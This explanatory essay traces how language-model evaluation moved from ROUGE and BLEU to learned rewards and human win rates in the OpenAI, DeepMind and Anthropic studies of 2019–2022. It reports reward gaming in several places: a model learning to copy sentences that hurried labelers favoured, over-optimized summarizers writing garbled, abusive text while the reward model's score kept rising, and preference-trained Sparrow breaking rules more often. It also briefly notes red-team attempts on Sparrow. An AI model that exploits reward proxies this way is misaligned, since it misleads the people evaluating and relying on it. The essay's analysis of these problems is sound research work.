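ROUGE ranks summarization systems fairly well when its scores are averaged over many articles. Using it as a reward for RL is harder, because it must separate good summaries of one article from mediocre summaries of the same article. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) tested whether it could. They used ratings that another team had collected in 2018 for 500 stories from CNN/Daily Mail, a standard collection of news articles with short reference summaries. Each story had its reference summary and one summary from each of four systems, including two of the Salesforce models by Paulus and colleagues. Five crowdworkers had rated each summary from −1 to 1.

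ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.29 with these ratings, and no version of BLEU did better than 0.32. Böhm and colleagues counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it was among the best two of its five. Only 39% of the summaries that ROUGE-1 classified as good met that standard. An RL algorithm that uses ROUGE as its reward would therefore often reinforce summaries that people don't like.

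Their replacement was a reward model that takes the article and the summary as input, with no reference text. They tried training it to predict each rating or, using the Bradley-Terry formula, to predict which of two summaries was rated higher. The second method usually worked better. On held-out ratings, the best version reached a correlation of 0.51, and 56% of the summaries it picked out were good.

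The most informative experiment changed only the reward. Böhm and colleagues took the system from *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*, which uses RL to select sentences and a second model to rephrase them. They trained the selector once with ROUGE as the reward and once with the learned reward. Three people then rated both summaries of each of 20 articles.

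| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Average human rating | Articles where it was rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 40.9 | 17.8 | 38.5 | 1.75 | 15% |
| Learned from ratings | 39.2 | 17.4 | 37.5 | 2.20 | 75% |

On 20 articles, these percentages mean 15 wins, 3 losses and 2 ties for the learned reward. If the two rewards were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The sample is too small to show how large the advantage is, but the study took two precautions that later studies did not always take. The training ratings came from an earlier project with different crowdworkers, so the model was not trained on its own judges' ratings. The team also capped the new system's summaries at 1.2 times the reference length, which was roughly the length of the original system's summaries.

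A second test, with five raters and 30 articles, compared three systems that copy sentences without rephrasing them. Their ROUGE-1 scores were 41.5, 40.0 and 39.6, and their average human ratings were 1.66, 2.27 and 2.52, which reverses the ranking. Böhm and colleagues point out that the system with the best ROUGE score produced longer summaries, which tends to raise the score, and sometimes repeated itself, which raters disliked. This result is weaker evidence for the learned reward, because the system people rated highest also received a bonus for choosing any of the article's first three sentences. The researchers had set the size of that bonus by reading the summaries.

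Böhm and colleagues featured human ratings in their abstract, whereas Paulus and colleagues had featured their best ROUGE score. Böhm and colleagues explained their lower ROUGE scores by saying that their system was not optimized for ROUGE.

### The labelers who rewarded copying

The OpenAI team cared about human judgment for a different reason. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) wanted to apply RL to tasks that only human judgment defines, partly because they thought this would matter for the safety of more capable systems. They treated people's preferences as the target and ROUGE as a side measurement, introducing their human results with the remark that "our goal is optimizing reward defined by humans, not ROUGE".

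"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) started from a version of the language model GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Freelance labelers hired through Scale AI read a text with four possible summaries and picked the best. An earlier version of the task asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but the ratings drifted as the model improved, and labelers who mostly answered 7 or 8 could pass the quality checks. The team trained a reward model on the labelers' choices, then used it to train GPT-2 with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

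The method worked well on two simpler tasks, continuing a passage of fiction in a cheerful style or in a vividly descriptive one. After training on 5,000 human choices for each task, labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time on the cheerful task and 86% on the descriptive one. On the cheerful task, they also preferred the trained model's continuations 77% of the time to those of a model whose reward came from an automatic classifier of positive and negative reviews.

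Summarization took 60,000 choices for each dataset, one of news articles and one of Reddit posts. For the final evaluation, the team drew 1,024 texts per pairing and gave each win to the summary that at least two of three labelers chose. These are the win rates of the model trained on human choices:

| Compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before this training | 96% | 91% |
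| GPT-2 after supervised training on reference summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Human-written reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

Majority voting makes such figures more extreme. If every labeler independently had an 88% chance of preferring the model on every post, the model would win 96% of the majority votes. Even 88% would be very surprising for a model of this size competing with human writers, and Ziegler and colleagues called the result worrisome. The likely explanation is in the last row of the table. Labelers liked the opening sentences of a text even better than the model's summary, and they preferred them to the human references 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news.

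The model had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which made up 71% of its sentences on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. It copied somewhat selectively, almost never starting with a greeting such as "hi" or "hello", even when the post did. But GPT-2 already skipped such openings before the training, so the reward model may not be the reason.

A sentence copied from an article is usually true. The researchers checked 30 of the copying model's summaries from each dataset and found 26 accurate on Reddit and 29 on news, compared with 8 and 19 for the supervised model, which paraphrased and often mixed up names. The instructions told labelers to penalize invented information and did not mention copying. But accuracy does not fully explain the labelers' choices, because the human references did not do well even though the researchers found them accurate and better at conveying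 the overall message. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the work, suggests that labelers wanted to work fast and followed the rule "if the summary copies, then select it". A copied sentence takes seconds to verify, so the win rate measured, to some extent, how quickly a labeler could check a summary.

Agreement rates pointed to the same problem, although the paper reports them inconsistently. In the main text, researchers and labelers chose the same one of four Reddit summaries 46% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. In the appendix, 46% is how often two labelers agreed, while a researcher and a labeler agreed 38% of the time and two researchers agreed 61% of the time. The figures for the cheerful-continuation task differ in the same way, so the main text probably used the wrong row. Whether the correct figure is 46% or 38%, labelers agreed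 with the researchers much less than the researchers agreed with one another.

Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged that testing a model with the labelers who had trained it, as they had done, is "perilous", because those labelers' judgments may not capture what matters. They printed samples so that readers could decide for themselves. They had also judged summaries privately throughout the project, but they felt uneasy about publishing verdicts on their own models and left out all but the accuracy check.

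The results were also noisier than one would expect from the number of comparisons. On Reddit, the model trained on 60,000 choices won only 40% of the time against one trained on 30,000. Sampling error across 1,024 posts can't explain a result ten points below an even split. The researchers warned that separate training runs varied considerably, and they could not afford to repeat each run with human labelers.

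The team blamed the poor labels mainly on speed. The system had collected new choices while the model was training, and each choice came back about 30 minutes after the model produced the summary. By the time Scale identified a careless labeler, some of that person's choices had already been used to train the reward model. The team planned to collect future labels in large batches so that there would be time to check them.

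### A new task and closer supervision

Stiennon and colleagues changed the texts as well as the labeling. They trained mainly on Reddit posts instead of news, because journalists put the main facts first and even the new labelers preferred a news article's copied opening to its reference summary. On Reddit posts, copying did poorly in human evaluations, although a year earlier the opening sentences had beaten the references 97% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues filtered the posts more strictly, which may explain some of the reversal, but most of it probably came from a change in how people judged summaries.

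"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" (2020) used only posts whose reference summary had between 24 and 48 tokens, very roughly 20 to 35 words, to limit the influence of length on the comparisons. The models' summaries also had to stay under 48 tokens. Labelers judged how faithfully a summary conveyed the post to someone who could read only the summary, so they had reason to penalize one that copied the post's opening but left out the poster's question.

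The labelers worked under very different conditions. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's announcement of the study, reports that the team hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, which removed the incentive to rush. The researchers trained the labelers before they started, answered their questions in a shared chat room, held individual video calls with them and monitored how often the labelers agreed with them. They also collected the comparisons in batches.

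On a subset of the data, labelers and researchers preferred the same summary 77% of the time, give or take 2 points. Two researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, give or take 4. These rates are not directly comparable with those from 2019, because guessing is right half the time with two summaries and a quarter of the time with four. A simple correction expresses agreement as a share of the possible improvement over guessing:

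$$\frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement by guessing}}{1 - \text{agreement by guessing}}$$

| Agreement on Reddit summaries | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher and labeler | 0.17 (0.28 by the main text's figure) | 0.54 |
| Two researchers | 0.48 | 0.46 |

This comparison is rough because the two studies used different summaries. It suggests that the researchers found the task about as hard as before, while the labelers' level of agreement rose from far below the researchers' to about the same.

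Researchers still often disagreed, and how often depended heavily on the pair of summaries. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) reports that researchers in the 2020 study agreed about 65% of the time on two samples from the same RL model, and about 80% when one summary was a human reference and the other came from a supervised model. After discussing their choices, they agreed about 95% of the time. Some of the initial disagreement must therefore have come from things that one of them had overlooked, although people also give way to each other in discussion.

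Disagreement also limits how high a win rate can go. Suppose that one summary in every pair is the better one and that each judge picks it with the same probability *q*. Two judges then agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

which equals 73% when *q* is about 84%. Under these assumptions, a model that wrote the better summary every single time would have a win rate of only 84% with one vote per comparison. The real ceiling depends on how close the summaries are, but a win rate of 70% from these labelers is clearly further from parity than it looks.

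### The results

All the main win rates use the reference summary, which the Reddit user had written, as the baseline:

| Model | Parameters | Win rate against the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 12 billion | 43% |
| Human feedback | 1.3 billion | 61% |
| Human feedback | 6.7 billion | 70% |
| Human feedback, adjusted for length | 6.7 billion | about 65% |

The comparison between the first two rows became the best-known finding. At the time, making a language model bigger was the most reliable way to improve it, but here a model trained on human comparisons did much better than one about ten times its size.

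The last row answers an obvious objection. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models had learned to write nearly as much as the limit allowed. To estimate how much this mattered, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry model with an extra term for length:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\!\left(x_A - x_B + b\,\log\frac{\text{length of } A}{\text{length of } B}\right)$$

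Here σ is the same function as in the reward model's training objective, $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the strengths of the two sources, and *b* measures how much labelers favor the longer summary. When the summaries are equally long, the logarithm is zero, and the formula gives the model's estimated win rate with the effect of length removed. The drop from 70% to 65% cuts the lead over 50% by a quarter. The method assumes that extra length helps every model in the same way, so it doesn't distinguish padding from added content.

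When labelers rated summaries one at a time, they gave a perfect overall score (7 out of 7) to 45% of the summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter model, 20% of those from the supervised model of the same size, and 23% of the human references. The largest improvement was in coverage, which is how much of the post's important information a summary includes. Some of the best model's summaries were still inaccurate.

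The 23% also shows that the references were not hard to beat. Reddit users write these summaries for their own posts, often as a quick line at the end. OpenAI said its models had probably not reached human level, because the references were "not the highest possible quality". The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah likewise noted in a LessWrong discussion, *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020), that beating references of uneven quality does not make the model superhuman.

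The team then gave the Reddit-trained models news articles, which are more than twice as long as the posts and written in a very different style. The models' original training on internet text had included news, but none of the human comparisons had. Labelers rated the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries nearly as high as the references. Its summaries were much shorter than the references because it had learned to stay under 48 tokens, and adjusting for length raised its ratings, though the same adjustment had counted against it on Reddit. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) pointed out that copying the first three sentences of the article scored between half a point and a point higher than the model on the seven-point scale.

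Stiennon and colleagues had evidence that it would have been a mistake to report the reward model's scores instead, though doing so would have taken almost no extra work. They trained several models with weaker and weaker KL penalties, which allowed more optimization against the reward model, and asked labelers to judge the summaries. Labelers liked the summaries more up to a point and then less, while the reward model's predictions kept rising. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wondered if he was too old to take up gymnastics, an over-optimized model wrote a summary that begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends in abuse. A score learned from human comparisons is still an automatic metric, and it became unreliable when a model was optimized against it hard enough.

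### Why people believed the win rate

Anyone with a system's outputs and the references can recompute a BLEU or ROUGE score, but readers outside OpenAI could not repeat the human comparison with the same 80 contractors, so they needed other reasons to trust the win rate.

The human-written summaries used as the baseline were public, so any later team could measure against them. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes an open reproduction of the 2020 study and reports win rates over the same kind of Reddit reference. The reproduction's models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters did better than OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. However, the language model GPT-3.5 judged the summaries, so these win rates can't be compared directly with those from OpenAI's labelers.

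OpenAI also released its 64,832 comparisons, so outsiders could see the summaries that labelers had compared. Gooding and Mansoor reprint two pairs that many labelers had judged. In one, two summaries of a question about a road trip across the United States got 11 votes each. In the other, all 22 labelers rejected a garbled summary of a post about dating a separated man. Gooding and Mansoor also found that a reward model trained on a mixture of easy and contested pairs predicted held-out choices better than one trained on the pairs with the most agreement.

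The conference reviews are direct evidence that the human comparisons persuaded specialists, because the reviewers saw almost nothing new in the method. One wrote that the paper "essentially presents nothing 'novel'" but still found its claims convincing, citing the careful human evaluation, the reported agreement rates and a website where readers could browse samples that the team had not hand-picked. Another, who mentioned "impressive results", raised their score from 2 to 6 after reading the team's reply.

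One reviewer wanted more comparisons with other groups' summarizers, such as Google's PEGASUS. Without them, the win rates compare OpenAI's models with each other and with Reddit users, but not with the best existing systems. Another reviewer complained that the paper had not tested its claim that ROUGE is a poor guide to what people want, since its models also had respectable ROUGE scores. The published version reports such a test, in which labelers preferred summaries optimized for the reward model to those optimized for ROUGE.

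The worry from 2019 about using the same people for training and evaluation remained. In the LessWrong discussion, the commenter nostalgebraist noted that the final judges were apparently the labelers whose choices had trained the reward model. The supervised models had learned only from Reddit users' summaries, so they were at a disadvantage.

The agreement rates suggest that the 2020 models had not merely picked up the labelers' quirks, as the 2019 models had. If they had, the labelers should have agreed with the researchers less often than the researchers agreed with each other, and they did not. But the researchers had written the definition of a good summary and trained the labelers to apply it, so high agreement shows only that the labelers had learned the researchers' standard. OpenAI accepted relying on that standard for summarization, where it thought the standard was fairly clear.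 It said that researchers' labels should probably not be the gold standard for tasks where people disagree about what a model should do, and that the people a model affects should help define good behavior and work as labelers.

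## How did win rates become the measure for models that follow instructions?

OpenAI's summarization researchers could use either ROUGE or human comparisons, because every Reddit post in their data came with a human summary to compare with the model's. From 2021, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind published models meant to answer open-ended questions or follow users' instructions. Many such requests have no reference text, and where one exists, overlap with it is weak evidence of quality. All three laboratories relied on human comparisons, but their judges, baselines and ways of counting differed too much for their win rates to be ranked together.

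### Questions with many good answers

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, tested how well ROUGE copes with open questions. They used ELI5, a dataset of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", such as how jellyfish function without brains. Reddit users had written about 12 answers per question, and researchers scored a system's answer by its ROUGE-L against whichever human answer it overlapped with most. Krishna and colleagues first built a system that took the top place on the public leaderboard. They then scored some texts that nobody would want as an answer:

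| Text scored | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG, an existing question-answering system | 16.1 |
| A human answer to some other question, picked at random | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR, another existing system | 18.5 |
| The question, repeated five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer, scored against the others | 21.2 |
| The new system | 24.4 |

Krishna and colleagues doubted that their system really wrote better answers than people, so they showed volunteers its answers beside the longest human ones. Of 203 judgments, 68% favored the human answer, 14% the system's and 18% neither.

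Good answers to an open question needn't resemble each other. One person explaining what causes traffic might write about traffic lights, and another might compare cars to water in a pipe. Even the two most similar human answers to a question had an average ROUGE-L score of only 26.2 against each other. Names and terms from the question also raise an answer's ROUGE-L score, which is why repeating the question does so well.

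People also had difficulty comparing long answers. The volunteers, mostly computer science graduate students, needed about two minutes per pair and often knew too little about the topic to tell whether an answer was correct. Krishna and colleagues concluded that human evaluation was necessary despite these difficulties.

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, say they made human comparisons their main metric because ROUGE-L failed in that study. WebGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to search the web and answer ELI5 questions. It quotes passages from the pages it has opened, so a labeler can check a claim against the quotation without researching the topic.

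Many of the requests from OpenAI's customers were even further from having a reference text. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors sort prompts that customers had typed into the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models:

| Type of request | Share |
|---|---|
| Generating text | 45.6% |
| Answering questions | 15.0% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarization | 4.2% |
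| Classification | 3.5% |
| Extracting information, and other | 5.4% |

Generation and brainstorming together make up about 57% of the requests, and classification and question answering about 18%. A program can score classification by counting correct labels, but it can't score a story this way. One of the paper's sample requests is for a story about a bear who befriends a seal. Translation, BLEU's original task, falls under rewriting here, so translation and summarization together make up at most 11% of the requests.

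The people who sent these prompts did not represent the general public. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

### How OpenAI tested InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues put all of each customer's prompts in either the training set or the test set. They removed near-duplicates and kept at most 200 prompts per customer. The test set had 3,196 prompts, fewer than two per customer on average, so no single customer's prompts could determine the result.

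The models that answered these prompts had 1.3, 6 or 175 billion parameters. At each size, the team compared plain GPT-3, an SFT version and versions trained further with RL. InstructGPT is the RL version that also kept training on ordinary internet text, to preserve abilities that RL might damage. The team also tested GPT-3 with a fixed prefix before the customer's request to steer it into following instructions. Two researchers each spent an hour writing prefixes, and the team used the one with the highest reward model score.

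OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI to judge the outputs. It chose people who ranked outputs and flagged sensitive content much as the researchers did, and who could write good responses to sensitive prompts. OpenAI computed win rates against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. The labelers also rated every output from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it followed the instruction. Customers did not judge the outputs, so labelers had to guess from the prompt alone what the customer had wanted.

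Most of the test prompts came from people using an early InstructGPT model, and they read like instructions. This put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because its users had learned to type the beginning of a text for it to continue. For example, they might write a list of baby names with the third entry left blank. The team therefore repeated the evaluation on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

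They also repeated it with held-out labelers, who came from the same two vendors but had supplied no training data and had not gone through the screening.

### What the labelers preferred

The best-known finding is that labelers preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to GPT-3 with 175 billion. The chart behind this claim shows both models' win rates against the SFT baseline. The team also ran direct comparisons at the largest size, with these results:

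| 175B InstructGPT compared with | InstructGPT's win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3 with the prefix | 71 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79 ± 4% |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals, and their width implies a few hundred comparisons per row. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a win rate of 85% corresponds to a lead of about 1.7 and a win rate of 71% to about 0.9, so two hours of work on the prefix made up roughly half of GPT-3's deficit.

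Results on the prompts written for GPT-3 were similar, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse there. The held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labelers did. They agreed with one another more often than the original labelers did (77.3 ± 1.3% compared with 72.6 ± 1.5%), even though OpenAI had not screened the held-out group.

An experiment with reward models gave further evidence that the labelers had similar tastes. Ouyang and colleagues divided the original labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on.

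InstructGPT had therefore learned more than the quirks of its 40 training labelers. It may still have learned the tastes of a narrow group, since they were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia and followed instructions that the researchers had written. The held-out labelers came from the same vendors, so their agreement doesn't show what a broader public would prefer.

InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about as often as the researchers did in the 2020 summarization study, where that agreement rate implied a ceiling of roughly 84% on win rates. InstructGPT still won 85% of its comparisons with GPT-3, probably because GPT-3's output was often plainly worse, which made these pairs easier to judge than the ones used to measure agreement.

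### FLAN, T0 and the standing of public benchmarks

FLAN and T0 are collections of public research datasets, with a written instruction added to each task. Training on such collections was the main alternative for making a model follow instructions, and earlier studies had found that it improved performance on tasks left out of training. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 separately on about a million examples from each collection, and kept the version of each model that their reward model scored highest.

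On customers' prompts, labelers rated the FLAN and T0 models about as highly as GPT-3 with the prefix. They rated the SFT model higher, although it was trained on only about 13,000 prompts with human-written responses. Against the SFT model, FLAN had a win rate of 29.8% and T0 26.8%, compared with 73.4% for InstructGPT (all ± 2).

From the win rates against the SFT model, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 87% of the time and the T0 model 88% of the time. In direct comparisons, it won 78% and 79% of the time. Sampling error probably doesn't explain a gap of nine points, so estimates made through a shared baseline can exaggerate a lead considerably.

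Ouyang and colleagues offer two reasons why the public collections did so poorly. Researchers build public datasets around tasks that a program can score easily, such as classification, and customers mostly wanted other things. It is also hard to assemble a public dataset with requests as varied as those of real users. Their heading for this result was blunt: "Public NLP datasets are not reflective of how our language models are used." (NLP is natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle human language.)

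The comparison was strong evidence against the idea that success on public tasks shows how useful a model will be to customers. But InstructGPT had trained on prompts from the same source as the test, and on the preferences of the labelers who judged most of it, while the FLAN and T0 models had trained on neither. Some of InstructGPT's lead must come from that match. A customer who mainly needed text sorted into categories might have ranked the models differently, and the result doesn't show that FLAN or T0 is poor training for the tasks they contain.

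Laboratories kept running public benchmarks, but often for a different purpose. In the InstructGPT study, they served partly to check whether training had made the model worse at some tasks. Reinforcement learning on customers' prompts lowered scores on several benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, and extra training on internet text recovered much of the loss.

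Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used benchmarks in much the same way for a conversational assistant they trained at Anthropic. They found that RLHF lowered small models' average scores on questions asked without worked examples but raised large models' scores. They cited this as evidence that the training barely reduced large models' abilities. They used human comparisons to show that people liked the assistant better.

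### Other laboratories, other judges

DeepMind published two systems of its own in 2022. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, describe GopherCite, which answers a question and backs the answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, extended the idea to conversation with Sparrow, which can search the web and also has to follow a set of rules. These are some of the main win rates for the systems outside the InstructGPT study:

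| System | Judges | Compared with | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Contractors with detailed instructions | Answers by people using the same browser | 56% |
| WebGPT | New contractors with brief instructions | Top-voted Reddit answers | 69% |
| GopherCite | Paid contractors | Top-voted Reddit answers that contain links | 42.9% |
| GopherCite | Paid contractors | Reference answers with Wikipedia evidence | 49.5% |
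| Anthropic's assistant | Crowdworkers | Responses by professional writers | about 57% |
| Sparrow | Paid contractors | GopherCite | 63% |

OpenAI and DeepMind wanted labelers who applied the researchers' standards. For WebGPT, contractors received a video and a long instruction document, and each comparison took them about ten minutes. In the full procedure, they marked how well the evidence supported each claim before choosing an answer. Labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with researchers 74% of the time. For GopherCite's training data, Menick and colleagues used only contractors whose preferences had matched the researchers' on at least 85% of test items.

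At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, and chose whom to keep by the quality of their writing rather than by how they labeled. Researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. Corrected for chance, that is 0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.48 for WebGPT's researchers and labelers. Bai and colleagues suspected that the roughly 320 examples behind the figure were an unusually hard sample. They also noticed that crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken web links, although they could have checked the links by clicking on them.

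Anthropic's crowdworkers talked with two models at once, chose the better reply at each turn and continued from there. An advantage over the InstructGPT evaluation was that they were judging answers to their own requests, so they didn't have to guess what somebody else had wanted.

The results against Reddit answers show how much a win rate depends on the baseline. WebGPT won 69% of its comparisons with top-voted ELI5 answers and GopherCite won 42.9%, but Menick and colleagues warn that the numbers are not comparable. They used only Reddit answers that contained a link, which were better than average, and left GopherCite's quotations in place. Nakano and colleagues used top-voted answers with or without links, and removed WebGPT's references so that labelers couldn't recognize its answers by them. The questions and the judges were also different.

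Nakano and colleagues compare WebGPT's 69% win rate with 23% for the system that Krishna and colleagues built. The 23% counts ties as half a win, which adds 9 points to the 14% of judgments that favored the system outright. WebGPT was clearly a large improvement, but some of the difference may come from using different judges and different human answers.

For the Reddit test, Nakano and colleagues hired people who had never seen their detailed instructions, because ordinary readers might not share the criteria in them. They still put more trust in the 56% win rate against their own demonstrators. WebGPT's style made its answers recognizable beside Reddit answers even without references, and many Reddit questions had attracted only a few hasty replies. The demonstrators wrote in a style similar to WebGPT's and supplied references that labelers could check.

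The 56% came against the same demonstrators who had written the examples WebGPT first learned from. A model that only imitates people shouldn't normally outperform them. WebGPT's best version improved on imitation by using best-of-n with 64 answers per question, without any reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's 57% win rate against professional writers should be interpreted more cautiously. Bai and colleagues warn that it may not carry over to real tasks, and nobody in that test was trying to make the assistant fail.

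Bai and colleagues at Anthropic converted their win rates into Elo scores, which are Bradley-Terry strengths in a different unit. A lead of 100 points means a win rate of 64%, 200 points means 76%, and 400 points means about 91%. This let them plot many models and training stages on one chart. They measured the scores relative to a 52-billion-parameter model, which they had trained to behave as if every request came after a prompt full of good example conversations.

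Elo scores can change from one study to the next. When Anthropic measured models of this kind again, the gaps between model sizes were smaller than in an earlier study. Bai and colleagues attributed this mainly to a change in how they sampled the models' responses. They also thought the crowdworkers might have changed, or might have come to expect more after weeks of talking to better models.

For Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues showed raters three responses at a time. One came from the model under test, and the other two came from versions of the underlying language model guided only by a prompt. One of these versions always searched the web for evidence and the other never did. Glaese and colleagues worried that raters who saw only two responses would choose based on whether a response included evidence, before reading carefully. With three responses, a model no better than the other two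 wins 33% of the time instead of 50%, so these preference rates can't be compared directly with win rates from two-way comparisons.

The papers also have no common standard for error bars. Menick and colleagues give 90% intervals, the error bars for WebGPT show one standard error, and those for Sparrow's preference rates cover 68%.

### Preference beside other measures

Only some of these teams treated a win rate as enough. Menick and colleagues led their abstract with ratings of individual answers. Contractors judged whether each answer was a reasonable reply and whether its quotation supported it. GopherCite's answers met both criteria for 80% of short factual questions and 67% of ELI5 questions. The human reference answers to the factual questions met both 83.5% of the time. GopherCite's 49.5% win rate on the factual questions shows that it roughly matched the references, but not that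 about one in five of its answers failed at least one criterion.

The comparison of Sparrow with GopherCite shows that the two kinds of measure can diverge. On 121 ELI5 questions, raters preferred Sparrow's answers 63% of the time (90% interval, 56% to 70%). Yet 54% of Sparrow's answers were reasonable and supported, compared with 59% of GopherCite's. The five-point difference is within the margin of error, so the evidence does not show that Sparrow's answers were worse supported, but it does suggest that better support was not why raters preferred them. In the GopherCite study, Menick and colleagues had found that raters often chose answers for their structure instead of their content. One rater said it was hard to choose when both answers gave much the same information in different words.

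Concern for safety also led Anthropic and DeepMind to report more than one number. An assistant that attempts every request will please most users but also help those who mean harm, while one that refuses every request is harmless but useless. Bai and colleagues gave each model separate Elo scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. Glaese and colleagues asked people to try to make Sparrow break a particular rule, such as the one against threatening statements, and they succeeded in 8% of conversations. In a separate experiment, training on preferences alone made responses much more popular with raters, but the models also broke rules more often.

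Win rates were also convenient for laboratories that trained on preferences, because the same comparisons could be used to train models and to test them. For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues collected many comparisons to evaluate different versions of the model, then reused them to train the reward model. Anthropic ran several models in its chat interface at once, so crowdworkers' choices both supplied training data and showed which model they preferred.

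Developers who didn't train on comparisons had less reason to report win rates. Glaese and colleagues note that Google and Meta didn't collect preferences between responses to train or evaluate their chatbots, LaMDA and BlenderBot 3, and instead had people score each response separately.

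## How do the same models score under the old measures and the new one?

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on standard research datasets as well as on customers' prompts, and reported the dataset scores in an appendix. Those scores show what readers might have concluded in 2022 if OpenAI had judged its models only by BLEU and ROUGE.

For translation, the models received 1,500 French sentences with an instruction to translate them into English. For summarization, they received 2,354 news articles, each followed by "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for a summary. The table shows scores for the models with 175 billion parameters. "PPO" is the RL model without InstructGPT's extra training on internet text.

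| Model | French to English, BLEU | News summaries, ROUGE-L | Human win rate over SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 38.92 | 0.196 | below 50% |
| SFT | 36.90 | 0.225 | 50% by definition |
| PPO | 24.16 | 0.227 | close to InstructGPT's |
| InstructGPT | 34.28 | 0.220 | 73.4 ± 2% |

GPT-3 has the best BLEU score, while PPO scores lower than even the smallest GPT-3, which has 1.3 billion parameters and scores 30.65. On ROUGE-L, the three models trained on human data beat GPT-3 and score almost the same as each other, with InstructGPT slightly behind SFT. InstructGPT is clearly ahead of SFT only on win rate.

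The ROUGE scores listed for news articles may come from a different dataset. The appendix lists the same twelve scores (four kinds of model in three sizes) for Reddit posts, identical to the third decimal. Such different texts would not produce identical scores, so somebody probably pasted one row over the other.

The same appendix covers seven other tests of language ability, such as reading comprehension and choosing the most likely ending to a passage. Without worked examples in the prompt, InstructGPT scores higher than SFT on four of the nine tasks, counting translation and summarization, and lower on five. These scores would not have led a reader to expect that labelers preferred InstructGPT nearly three times out of four.

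The labelers read replies to customers' requests, while BLEU scored translations from a research dataset. The task differed as well as the measure, and either could explain the different results. The comparison therefore doesn't show that BLEU and ROUGE missed an improvement that labelers noticed.

### Did InstructGPT lose some of its ability to translate?

The simplest explanation for the low BLEU scores is that reinforcement learning made the models worse at translation. OpenAI treated the low scores as a real loss and called such losses an "alignment tax", meaning a drop in other abilities caused by training a model to do what people want. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement of InstructGPT, OpenAI warned that developers are less likely to adopt a technique that makes models worse at tasks people care about.

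Formatting errors probably explain little of PPO's low translation score. The evaluation software kept only the first line of each output, so an opening remark on its own line would have ruined the score, but worked examples in the prompt should mostly fix this. On DROP, a reading test with very short reference answers, examples raised PPO's score from 13.08 to 27.78. In translation, fifteen examples raised it only from 24.16 to 26.58, while GPT-3 reached 39.93.

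Freer wording could still explain some of the drop, since Ouyang and colleagues report no human ratings of these translations. In Shu and colleagues' study, a Japanese-to-English model lost eight BLEU points and readers hardly noticed. But PPO scored almost fifteen points below GPT-3, and worked examples barely helped, so a loss of skill more likely explains most of the gap.

Extra training on internet text closed about two-thirds of that gap. A stronger KL penalty was not a substitute. In an experiment with the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the team used the penalty to keep the model close to GPT-3 itself. Even at 100 times its usual strength, the penalty did not restore scores on two reading tests, and the reward fell sharply.

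InstructGPT remained 4.6 BLEU points behind GPT-3 in translation. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it did not have to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities as measured by academic tests. That claim is too strong for translation, where the InstructGPT paper acknowledges that the model still lagged.

Adding the internet text raised BLEU by ten points but made little difference to the win rate among labelers. Their ratings also stayed about the same when the team varied the weight given to that text in training.

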